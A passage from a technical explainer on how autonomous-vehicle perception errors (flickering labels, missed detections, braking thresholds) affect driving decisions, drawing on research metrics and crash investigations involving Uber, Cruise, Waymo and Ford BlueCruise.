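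Jamwal also combined the labels in a three-dimensional map, where they seemed much steadier, with an average of 95.7% of the evidence at each location supporting a single category. But each location appeared in only 1.5 frames on average, and agreement is automatic for a location that appears only once. The study covers mostly static scenery, so its percentages cannot be applied to pedestrians, but having few frames can inflate agreement in the same way for any object that a car's sensors detect only briefly.

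Traffic signs provide a cleaner test because a sign never changes category. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) hand-labelled 50,732 frames of video from Indian roads and found that three existing systems scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower at detecting signs in the full video than in still images selected from the same recordings. Flickering labels explain only part of the gap, because the stills excluded frames with severe glare or blur. With its main stabilising step removed, their own system changed a sign's label in 2.23% of pairs of consecutive observations.

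At ten observations a second, that rate would mean one change every four or five seconds, far less often than in the worked example. But the average can be low even when a few objects' labels change constantly, if most objects' labels never change. The pedestrian in Tempe was one of the difficult cases, so a low average for the whole fleet would have been a poor guide to how often her label changed.

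Labels also flicker outside driving. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) shows a classifier that briefly stops labelling a rabbit as a rabbit in night-time video. Linking the detections into tracks made the labels steadier and raised the classification score by up to 5% without retraining the classifier.

### The remedies and what they cost

Developers can try to make the detector steadier. Wang and colleagues trained CenterPoint to make similar errors on the same object at different moments, which raised its stability for vehicles from 80.52 to 86.00 and for pedestrians from 68.40 to 73.14. However, that version's accuracy for pedestrians fell from 69.50 to 67.82. The other remedies leave some flickering in place and limit its effect on the prediction.

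Software can keep a probability for each category instead of choosing one label per frame. Apollo combines the detector's probabilities along the whole track with the probability of each change of category, which its developers estimated from many recorded trajectories. A single frame labelled "vehicle" in a long series of "pedestrian" frames then has little effect. Autoware runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model of the same object side by side, so the track continues when the label changes between them. *IMM-MOT* (2025) uses several motion models for every object, because a car may drive straight, turn and stop within one track.

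This takes more computation, and the later programs have to use the probabilities. Shah and colleagues found that most prediction programs ignore them. Even if the software keeps a 20% chance that an object is a pedestrian about to cross, someone must decide how hard the car should brake in response. Braking every time would bring back the false alarms that Uber had tried to avoid. Combining frames helps only if the errors differ from frame to frame, and a person pushing a bicycle may look equally ambiguous in all of them.

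**Tracking without regard to category.** *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) points out that a misjudged category can easily interrupt a tracker that matches only objects of the same class. Its own tracker matches detections first, then gives the track its most frequent label. Uber's later rule, which kept all earlier positions when the category changed, had a similar purpose. In the worked example, keeping those positions would bring the error back down to 0.12 metres, provided that the label did not also determine the predicted direction of travel.

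The category still helps with matching, though. Two pedestrians can stand much closer together than two parked cars, so a search distance that suits cars may join two people into one track. A tracker that ignores labels may also confuse a driver who has just stepped out with the car beside them, and give the person the history of a stationary vehicle. Taking the most frequent label also delays corrections. If the detector misclassifies an object for the first second, the object keeps the wrong label for at least another second after the detector starts classifying it correctly.

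To delay label changes, Mishra and colleagues keep the five most recent labels for each sign. Their software accepts a label once it appears at least three times with sufficient confidence, then replaces it only if another label also appears three times and has clearly higher confidence. This reduced the rate of label changes from 2.23% to 0.69% and raised accuracy from 65.17% to 75.33%.

Steadier labels did not always improve accuracy. When the software locked a label based on confidence alone, without counting, the label changed less often than it did with no locking, but accuracy fell to 62.64%. The software had locked in some momentary mistakes. Adding the tracking, stabilising and filtering steps to a competing system also lowered its accuracy, from 72.90% to 66.98%.

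The car also keeps moving while the software waits for matching labels. In the researchers' road trial, the software looked for signs about five times a second, so collecting three matching labels took at least 0.4 seconds. At the trial's top speed of 71 km/h, the car travelled about 8 metres in that time. The software failed to settle on a label for a few signs that were visible only briefly. People pose a further difficulty because, unlike signs, they can really change category, as when a pedestrian gets on a bicycle.

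A system can divide the space around the car into small cells and mark each as empty or occupied. The car then avoids occupied cells whatever they contain, so a wrong label cannot make an obstacle disappear. These maps also flicker. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) scores how much they change between frames, and warns that any procedure that makes the output change less can raise the score, even if it reduces accuracy.

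A map of occupied cells shows where something is now. Unless the system also estimates how the contents of those cells move, the car reacts only when they enter its path. The person in the worked example needs about 1.4 seconds to get there. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and is 20 metres from the crossing point, it can stop by braking gently at 2.5 metres per second squared, provided it predicts the crossing at once. If it waits until the person is in its path, it has less than 6 metres left and must brake at almost 9 metres per second squared, near the limit of what tyres can do on a dry road.

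A tracker's memory matters when the detector stops finding someone, such as a person who passes behind a parked van or the pedestrian whom a Cruise car lost from tracking in San Francisco in October 2023. Autoware sets a track's lifetime to one second by default. *Albireo* keeps a missing object for at most two consecutive frames, because the estimated position drifts when no detection corrects it. The tracker moves a hidden person forward as if they were still walking, so if they stop just as they disappear, it will place them 1.4 metres too far along after one second. The longer the tracker keeps a missing object, the more the car depends on the assumption that the object is still moving as it was.

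### When the label is stable and the prediction is still wrong

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran into the back of a city bus because its software wrongly predicted the bus's motion. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible connection, and had pulled out of a stop ahead of the car. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a filing to NHTSA, the software at first perceived both sections, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. When the bus then slowed down, the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car began to brake too late.

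Nothing in the filing suggests that the label flickered. The software recognised that the two sections belonged together and kept tracking the one that had disappeared, as a tracker normally should. Its mistake was giving more weight to the hidden section's expected movement than to the slowing of the visible section directly ahead. In this case, the vehicle might have braked sooner if the tracker had a shorter memory or treated the rear section as a separate object.

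Cruise estimated the impact speed at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. In the Associated Press' *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus* (2023), the company called the crash a fender-bender and said that no one was hurt. Cruise had introduced the faulty behaviour ten weeks earlier, in a software release on 12 January. It updated all its vehicles two days after the crash, and the recall covered 300 driving systems.

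Waymo's cars made a different error in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards in the central turn lane. The tow truck was driving straight ahead, but the pickup hung at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured no one. Neither car was carrying passengers.

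Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. A pickup normally travels in the direction its wheels allow, but this one was moving backwards and partly sideways. Waymo does not describe the calculation, but the software most likely gave too much weight to the way the pickup was pointing and too little to the way it was moving. Flickering would not explain the error, because the angle was persistent and the software could have observed it for some time.

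The second collision also shows that an error can repeat across a fleet. Two human drivers might have judged the odd-looking load differently, but both cars ran software with the same fault. Waymo updated its vehicles between 20 December and 12 January, and the recall covered 444 of them. Both companies reported that their updates had dealt with the problem, but neither filing explains what changed in the prediction software, so outsiders cannot tell whether the developers added a special rule for bendy buses and badly towed trucks or gave observed movement more weight for every kind of object.

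## Which perception errors change what the machine does?

A perception error affects safety when it changes the motion plan and the car has too little time to correct it. Cruise and Waymo recognized some of these errors only after their cars hit a bus and a pickup, respectively. The usual accuracy scores are a poor way to find such errors before a crash.

The most common score, mean average precision, combines precision (the share of detections that are real objects) with recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds). It gives every object in a category the same weight. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

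### The same error at 80 metres and at 15

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and oncoming traffic prevents it from moving over. It can brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. Its planner passes an object without slowing if the predicted gap between the object and the side of the car is at least 1 metre.

A detector can make the same error with a parked car 80 metres ahead and with a cyclist 15 metres ahead who is riding along the lane edge at 5 metres per second. In each case, it places the object one metre too far to the side. The true gap is 0.4 metres, but the planner expects 1.4 metres and keeps its speed.

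| | Parked car | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ahead | 80 m | 15 m |
| Closing speed | 15 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Time until the car draws level | 5.3 s | 1.5 s |
| Time left before the car must brake at its limit | 4.3 s | 0.8 s |
| New detections in that time, at ten per second | 42 | 7 |

If the detector corrects itself after one second, the car can still stop behind the parked car by braking gently, at about 1.7 metres per second squared. To avoid overtaking the cyclist, it would have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is beyond its limit. Even at full braking, it would pass 40 centimetres from the cyclist, travelling 5.5 metres per second faster.

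A standard accuracy test could count both detections as correct. Kaul and colleagues, for example, matched a detection to a real object if their centres were within 2 metres. The direction of an error matters too, because a car brakes too late for an object that seems further away than it is. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) therefore proposes a score that rejects a detection if it places the object's nearest surface too far away.

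Missing a distant object can be worse than missing a closer one. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, removed a stationary obstacle from the input of a planner whose car was travelling at 14 metres per second and needed about 30 metres to stop. By their measure, missing the obstacle was most serious at 30 metres. At 20 or 25 metres, the car would have hit it even if the detector had found it.

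### Comparing two plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by its effect on the plan. They run one planner twice, first with the true objects, as marked by human annotators, and then with the detector's objects. The planner is a neural network that divides the surroundings into 30-centimetre squares and estimates the probability that the car will be in each square at each moment over about four seconds. Their score, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

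PKL(A) = Σ D( p(x | o*) ‖ p(x | A(s)) )

A is the detector, s is the sensor data, o* is the set of true objects and x is the car's future position. The sum runs over the future moments. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P × ln(P ÷ Q)

For example, suppose the planner gives a 90% chance that the car will drive on and a 10% chance that it will stop when it receives the true objects. If a phantom object directly ahead changes these chances to 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 1.15. If a phantom in a nearby car park changes them to 88% and 12%, the divergence is about 0.002.

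Philion and colleagues tested PKL on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. When they deleted five vehicles from each scene, PKL worsened more if the vehicles were close or fast, while the dataset's own detection score stayed roughly the same. They also showed people pairs of errors that the two scores ranked differently. In 79% of 730 responses, people judged the error with the worse PKL to be more dangerous. This is modest evidence, because the respondents were online workers and some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

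Li and Yang object that the size of a change in plan is not a reliable measure of its harm. A long detour around a phantom traffic cone can be harmless, but a slight change of course can be enough to hit a real cone. They instead measure how much an error changes the planner's preference for the best action over the alternatives.

In one of their examples, a car 2 metres wide can drive on or brake hard. Driving on loses 10 points if a cone is in the way and nothing otherwise, while braking always loses 5. The cone is actually 2 to 3 metres to the left of the car's centre line, so driving on is better by 5 points. If the detector places it within a metre of that line, braking seems better by 5 points, which shifts the difference between the two options by 10. Placing the cone 2 to 3 metres to the right would be a larger position error but would leave the 5-point preference for driving on unchanged.

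Ten drivers compared pairs of scenarios that the two planning scores ranked differently. They agreed with Li and Yang's score 61% of the time and with PKL 39% of the time. The researchers also tracked a detector through 15 rounds of training. Its standard accuracy score tended to keep rising, but neither planning score improved significantly after the seventh round.

### When better detection leads to worse braking

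In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) tested whether better detection leads to better decisions. They ran the same detector on each camera image at a lower and a higher resolution, gave both results to the same driving software, and scored each decision against the true scene. For braking, the penalty covered braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing commands. Across several datasets and planners, when switching to the higher resolution changed the penalty, it raised it in 34–62% of cases.

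In one frame, the detector found a bus at the higher resolution that it had missed at the lower one. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software placed it in the path and braked hard. Across 850 nuScenes scenes, the higher resolution changed the braking penalty in only 2,893 of 34,149 frames. Using it on every frame reduced the total penalty by 1.1%, but the uncertainty range ran from an 18% increase to a 17% reduction. Using it only on the frames where it helped most, chosen with hindsight and making up at most a fifth of all frames, would have reduced the total penalty by 31%.

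Swapping a detector for one that found a similar share of objects made 45.5% of the affected braking frames worse in one test and 52.4% in another. Three clear upgrades still made 41–44% of affected frames worse, so the better detectors helped more often than they harmed, but not by much.

Missed objects pose a special problem because the software has no detection to re-examine. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, add a hypothetical object at many different positions and check where it would change the planner's action:

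Z(S) = { x : π(S with an object at x) ≠ π(S) }

Missing an object changes what the machine does only if detecting it would have changed the planner's action. For a car driving straight ahead, the positions where this is true usually form a corridor in front of it. If the car is already braking as hard as it can, there are no such positions. The software examines the part of the image that covers these positions at high resolution. It also rechecks the detections responsible for the current action, in case one of the detected objects doesn't exist.

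With about a quarter of the pixels, this method chose the same action as full high-resolution processing in 97.5–98.7% of frames. When the low-resolution pass had missed the object that required braking, agreement was 88–94%, 13–17 percentage points higher than with a uniform medium resolution. But the high-resolution detector can also be wrong, so matching its action doesn't guarantee the correct one. And when the low-resolution pass missed a pedestrian or cyclist who required braking, the method found them only 24–45% of the time.

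Kaul and colleagues do without a planner. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed to avoid it. If the object's speed is constant, this is

v² ÷ (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the closing speed, R is the distance and t is the reaction time. With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the cyclist in the earlier example requires 4.2 metres per second squared and the parked car 1.5. For a phantom, they estimate how much speed the car would lose by braking for it.

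Error counts can be misleading by this measure. One system produced fewer phantom cars on nuScenes than another (36,239 against 40,172), but they lasted longer and would have slowed the vehicle about 50% more in total. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. Many of the rest were also harmless, but were rated critical because the calculation ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, since an error in one can change the severity of an error in the other.

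### Adding realistic errors to a simulation

A perception error model lets researchers study how errors affect a whole drive. It is a statistical imitation of a perception system's mistakes, which a simulator adds to its exact knowledge of the scene:

response = DP(W + E)

The simulator adds perception errors to the true set of objects and passes the result to the driving policy, the software that decides how to move. It therefore doesn't have to generate realistic camera images or laser points, which would take a lot of computing power. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed this approach with hand-made error models, and *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) later fitted models to real data.

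They ran Apollo's perception software on the nuScenes recordings and compared its output with the human annotations. They divided the area around the car into zones and estimated the typical errors in distance and direction for each zone and level of visibility. They also estimated how likely the software was to detect an object in the next frame, depending on whether it had detected that object in the current one.

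These last two probabilities matter because the detection rate alone does not show how long the gaps in detection last. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in 80% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the pedestrian in five given consecutive frames is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9⁴, or about 1 in 8. At ten frames per second, five misses in a row would leave the car without a detection of the pedestrian for about half a second.

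Piazzoni and colleagues then ran Apollo's driving software 500 times for each combination of three sensor sets and three scenarios. When a pedestrian walked out in front of the car, the version with camera errors came within one metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. The versions with lidar errors, or with errors from lidar, camera and radar combined, never came that close. The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, but got the pedestrian's position wrong. Its rate of coming within one metre fell to 59.0% when there was also a slow vehicle ahead, because the car drove more slowly.

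*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also adds errors between perception and control. Missed detections, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and drifting errors in direction all significantly increased the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the car closer to obstacles but did not significantly increase those odds in the scenario tested. According to *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, researchers have used error models to estimate how often automatic emergency braking fails. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) focuses on random jumps, measurement noise and bias within fixed limits.

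The results depend on how well the model matches the real errors. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that validating a model fitted to real data would require physical tests. Their fitted models also leave out errors in classifying objects, so the models could not reproduce the way the labels kept changing in the Tempe crash.

### Replayed data and closed-loop tests

In open-loop testing, researchers replay recorded data and score the software's plan, but the plan doesn't affect the software's next input. In closed-loop testing, the simulator moves the car according to the plan and generates the next input from the car's new position.

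The Tempe crash shows the limits of replaying recorded sensor data. If Uber's car had braked steadily at 2.6 metres per second squared, it would have been 1.3 metres behind its recorded position after one second and about 12 metres behind after three. The recorded lidar data would therefore show the pedestrian from places the braking car had not yet reached.

Replay needs few resources and is repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that it cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from mistakes. Some benchmarks are designed to narrow this gap. NAVSIM, which scores short plans made from recorded scenes, now includes extra views rendered near the human driver's path. But *LaWanle* (2026) notes that a model is still never given a view that results from its own plan.

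Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results from open-loop and closed-loop tests. Across seven driving systems, they found no significant correlation between the closed-loop driving score and the average distance between the planned path and the recorded reference path. They also cite an earlier finding that a simple network could get top open-loop results on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration, without any information about the road ahead.

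NAVSIM's combined score, which covers collisions, staying on the road and progress, predicted closed-loop rankings much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Its collision component alone reached only 0.45. The system with the best collision result came fifth in the closed-loop test, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. The closed-loop score therefore doesn't measure only safety, and eight systems are too few for firm conclusions. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) reports weaker correlations, from 0.42 to 0.66, for models that combine vision and language.

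*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that researchers run closed-loop tests in simulation for safety reasons. *LaWanle* warns that software can overfit to the artificial images and few scripted scenes of CARLA, a widely used simulator.

The 2026 methods for judging single decisions have had mixed results in closed-loop tests. Pham Cong and Luong compared the single-step effect of an upgrade with its effect over eight seconds of simulated driving. The two measurements matched on whether the upgrade helped in 57% of 70 cases, which is not clearly better than chance. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues ran their blind-spot method on 155 CARLA routes. With this method, the car braked hard unnecessarily 3.07 times per run, compared with 3.97 with full high-resolution processing. The car also had fewer preventable collisions, but that difference was not statistically significant.

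### How small errors can compound

In a closed loop, one error can make the next more likely. Software that learns to drive by imitating people learns mostly from examples of cars that are well positioned in their lanes. If a small steering error takes the car towards the kerb, the view becomes less familiar and a second error becomes more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

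Suppose a task has T steps. In situations that the expert would reach, the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step. A bad step costs at most 1, and in the worst case the learner never recovers from its first mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sketches the argument from there. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1), which is at most ε. That mistake spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives an expected extra cost of at most

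ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) ÷ 2

With ten decisions per second and ε = 0.001, the limit is about 5 bad steps for a 10-second drive and about 20 for a 20-second drive. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) concludes that plain imitation cannot avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case.

If the learner can recover, the growth is only linear. Suppose it returns to normal within k steps of each mistake and its error rate does not rise. It then makes about εT mistakes, each adding at most k bad steps, for a total of at most kεT. If recovery takes five steps, the 20-second drive has at most one bad step on average instead of 20.

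Developers can make recovery more likely by disturbing the expert during data collection, so that the data includes corrections. They can also let the learner act and have the expert label what it should have done. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that this kind of access to the expert does not improve the worst case, which is unsurprising if some mistakes are irreversible. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) gives a condition under which errors would not compound for a learner that knows how its actions change the world. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that experiments favouring interactive training typically do not separate its benefits from the effect of the loss function, the formula that penalises mistakes during training.

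For steering and braking, errors can grow even faster than quadratically with the length of the task. The argument above is based on how often the learner's action differs from the expert's, but a learned steering angle is almost always slightly different. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors in such tasks can grow exponentially, even if the physical system is stable. Expert data that covers enough situations prevents this.

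### When the score depends on the planner

The main objection to planner-centred scores is that they may be valid for only one planner. Piazzoni and colleagues argue that no perception metric easily generalises to every driving policy, because one policy may handle phantom objects well but misclassified objects badly, while another does the reverse.

The 2026 experiments support this. In Pham Cong and Luong's study, the upgrade changed the penalty for both driving systems in 79 frames, and in 40 of those it helped one system and harmed the other. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested two planners in closed loop with the true objects as input. One succeeded in 89.7% of the tests and the other in 56.8%, so the second often failed even with perfect detection. Improvements to three detectors all helped the first planner, but only two of them helped the second.

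Li and Yang reply that this dependence is not necessarily a drawback, as long as developers verify the planner first and compare only scores from the same planner. That answer suits a company testing its own car, because the errors that matter are those that affect that car. It is less useful for a public ranking of detectors that many different cars might use.

The results of Kaul and colleagues' braking calculation don't depend on a planner, but they do depend on assumptions about reaction times and movement. They recommend it for finding cases to examine, not for certifying safety. Another option is to repeat the analysis for each planner. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues did this when they switched to a planner that followed a curved path. Regions calculated for the new planner led to the same action as full high-resolution processing in 97.1–98.5% of frames, compared with 94.6–97.1%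 for regions calculated for the old planner.

Verifying the planner is essential because a faulty one can hide perception errors. If the planner ignores an object, failing to detect that object changes neither the plan nor the score. During the one-second hold on braking in Tempe, for example, the plans for the detected scene and the true scene might have differed little, because the car would not have braked in either case.

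## Why do brakes and warnings stay off when there is an obstacle ahead?

A car can detect an obstacle and still not brake, because its designers have to decide how much evidence should trigger the brakes. If they require too little, the car brakes for signs and bridges, but if they require too much, it may hit something that its sensors have partly recognised. Uber's one-second action suppression was one response to this problem. Cars sold to the public use others, such as minimum confidence levels and speeds above which some functions ignore stationary objects.

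### The cost of false alarms and misses

Suppose the software estimates a probability p that the object ahead is a real hazard. C_false is the cost of braking hard for nothing, and C_miss is the cost of not braking for a real hazard. The expected cost of braking is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of not braking is p × C_miss. Braking is therefore the better choice when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

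If missing an obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above about 0.1%. Braking for nothing is more dangerous when a lorry is following closely. If a miss is then only 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 1%.

Real emergencies are so rare that even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system checks the road ten times a second and wrongly reports an emergency in one check in a million. In 1,000 hours of driving, it makes 36 million checks and raises 36 false alarms, while the driver might meet one real emergency. Even if the system catches that emergency, only one alarm in 37 is real. According to the formula, braking at every alarm is still worthwhile if a miss is more than 36 times as bad as a false alarm. But the car would brake hard for nothing about once every 28 hours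 of driving, and many owners would probably switch the system off.

Waiting a second to confirm the hazard removes many false alarms, but how many depends on how long the errors last. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing at each check, fewer than one in 1,000 lasts through ten more checks. If the chance is 90%, as it might be for a steady radar reflection from a bridge, about 35% last that long.

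At 45 mph, the car travels 20 metres during the one-second delay. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 29 metres to stop, so it must detect the obstacle from at least 49 metres away. At 75 mph, it needs about 114 metres. The delay does no harm if the car detects the obstacle early enough, but at high speed it must do so at distances where its sensors are less reliable.

False braking can also hurt people. On 24 November 2022, a Tesla on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge changed lanes and then slowed abruptly from about 55 mph to 20 mph, according to the police report. Eight vehicles crashed, and nine people had minor injuries. The driver said Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was on, but the police could not confirm this, so the case is only a probable example of false braking.

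### Ford's rules for warning and braking

The Ford Mustang Mach-Es in the two BlueCruise crashes had three functions that could have responded to a stopped car, and the NTSB describes different rules for each.

| Function | What it does | Evidence it needs | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning | Alerts the driver with a display and a chime | No set confidence level; radar alone is enough if the object is moving | The driver cannot switch it off |
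| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes if the driver does not respond adequately | The highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, from radar and camera data combined | The driver can switch it off until the next start |
| Adaptive cruise control | Keeps a set speed and slows behind other vehicles | Enough evidence that the object is a hazard | Above 65 mph, it ignores vehicles that the sensors have never seen moving |

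The first two rules roughly reflect how much harm a false alarm can do. Braking requires stronger evidence than a warning because unnecessary emergency braking can cause a crash, while an unnecessary chime is annoying. A warning also has to come earlier, because the driver needs time to respond. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked away from the road took an average of 1.5 to 2 seconds to react to a hazard. At 72 mph, a car travels 48 to 64 metres in that time.

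Ford does not publish how its confidence levels correspond to probabilities, so outsiders cannot compare level 5 with the threshold in the formula. Above 65 mph, the cruise control will not slow down for a vehicle that has been stationary since the sensors first detected it, however strong the evidence that the vehicle is there. It can respond to a queue if the sensors detected the cars while they were still moving, but not to a car that had already broken down when it came into range.

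Ford told the NTSB it chose this rule because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stationary vehicles, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. Ford also said the risk of picking out the wrong object grows with distance, and therefore with speed. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph rule.

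BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, only automatic emergency braking or the driver could stop the car for a vehicle that had already broken down. Ford told the NTSB that in current emergency braking systems, detection confidence would be too low to trigger braking for a stationary vehicle under a combination of conditions such as high speed, darkness and nearby vehicles changing direction. Drivers could also use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off.

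The Mach-E had done well in independent braking tests, but at much lower speeds. NHTSA's rating programme and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, tested automatic braking for a stopped car ahead at up to 25 mph. Euro NCAP tested it at up to about 50 mph. A car has nine times as much kinetic energy at 75 mph as at 25 mph, so the good results were a poor guide to braking on a motorway.

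### Philadelphia: detected 0.4 seconds before impact

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Hyundai Elantra was stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 behind a disabled Toyota Prius. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around both cars. A Ford behind the Genesis, travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, then hit the Elantra.

One of the Ford's recorders saved data every 0.2 seconds during the last two seconds before the crash. The table shows the combined radar and camera data on the vehicle directly ahead.

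| Seconds before impact | Ford's speed (mph) | Vehicle detected ahead | Confidence | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 | Moving, 71 m ahead and 4.7 m to the right | 0 | None |
| 1.8 | 71.0 | Moving, 71 m ahead and 5.1 m to the right | 0 | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 | None | 0 | None |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | Stationary, 15 m ahead | 0 | None |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | Stationary, 8 m ahead | 0 | None |
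| 0 | 72.3 | Stationary, at the point of impact | 0 | Requested |

The NTSB concluded that the moving vehicle was probably the Genesis and that the stationary one matched the Elantra. The system requested a warning at some point in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to react, and the recorder did not store whether she received it. The system never requested emergency braking.

The system detected the Elantra so late that removing the confidence threshold would have achieved little, even though the Elantra registered at 0 and the brakes required 5. The following estimates assume that 0.2 seconds after the system requests braking, the car's deceleration reaches 1 g, which the NTSB considers typical for such a car on a dry, level road.

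| When the system requests full braking | Speed on reaching the Elantra |
|---|---|
| Never (what happened) | 72 mph |
| 0.4 seconds before impact | About 67 mph |
| 1 second before impact | About 50 mph |
| 2 seconds before impact | The car stops about 6 metres short |

The result for two seconds depends heavily on how hard the car can brake. At 0.8 g, it would still have hit the Elantra at roughly 24 mph. Even so, the comparison shows that late detection mattered far more than any suppression of braking in the last 0.4 seconds.

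The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra earlier, but not during the last two seconds before impact. At 2.0 seconds, the Ford was about 64 metres from the stopped Elantra, and the system placed the Genesis 71 metres ahead in the next lane, already past the Elantra. The combined system still took another 1.6 seconds to register the Elantra. Because the recording is short, the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis had changed lanes or how long the Elantra had already been visible.

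The camera system did not detect a threat at any point in the recording, so the NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from radar alone. Yet a stored image from one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 metres ahead and what appears to be a person beside it. The person could not have triggered the brakes, because the car's pedestrian detection worked only up to 50 mph.

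The record is not enough to fully distinguish late detection from suppression, because it covers only the vehicle that the software had selected as the one ahead, not everything the sensors picked up. Radar receives many reflections from stationary objects, and the NTSB notes that manufacturers may delay or prevent emergency braking for a stationary vehicle detected only by radar. If Ford's software had discarded earlier reflections from the Elantra as roadside clutter, the record could look the same as if the radar had missed the car.

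Earlier detection might not have been enough, either. At 71 mph, the cruise control would not have responded to the Elantra because the sensors had never detected it moving. Emergency braking would still have required the highest level of confidence. At the 45 mph speed limit, the cruise control's rule would not have applied, and the speed would have been within Euro NCAP's test range. The NTSB concluded that at that speed the systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

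### San Antonio: no record of what the sensors detected

The Ford hit a stationary Honda CR-V at 74.7 mph in San Antonio on 24 February 2024. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was visible from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Some of the Honda's rear or hazard lights were probably on. Another driver had swerved around it, but the NTSB calculated that she was at least five seconds ahead of the Ford, too far for her car to have hidden the Honda until the last moment.

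Two recorders from the San Antonio car show that emergency braking was switched on but that the system never requested it. The module that would have stored the radar and camera detections recorded nothing about the crash. In a footnote, the NTSB takes the missing request to mean that the system did not detect a hazard. But the Philadelphia car's airbag recorder also showed no request, even though that car's combined sensors had briefly detected the Elantra. The San Antonio system could also have detected the Honda, but with too little confidence to brake, so the evidence doesn't show whether it missed the Honda or detected it and suppressed the response.

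Above 65 mph, the cruise control would not have responded to the Honda even if the sensors had identified it perfectly. The NTSB listed as a contributing factor that the car's automation, including emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the Honda. For the Philadelphia crash, it cited the car's speed and Ford's failure to limit it, but did not list the automation's inability to detect and respond as a factor.

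Ford told CNN, in a statement carried by KVIA, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's conclusion that the conditions in both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of the warning and braking systems, because a car can work as designed and still hit a stationary vehicle without braking.

### Mountain View: accelerating after losing the car ahead

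Adaptive cruise control usually speeds up again when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane. This is dangerous if that vehicle was hiding an obstacle the system cannot recognise.

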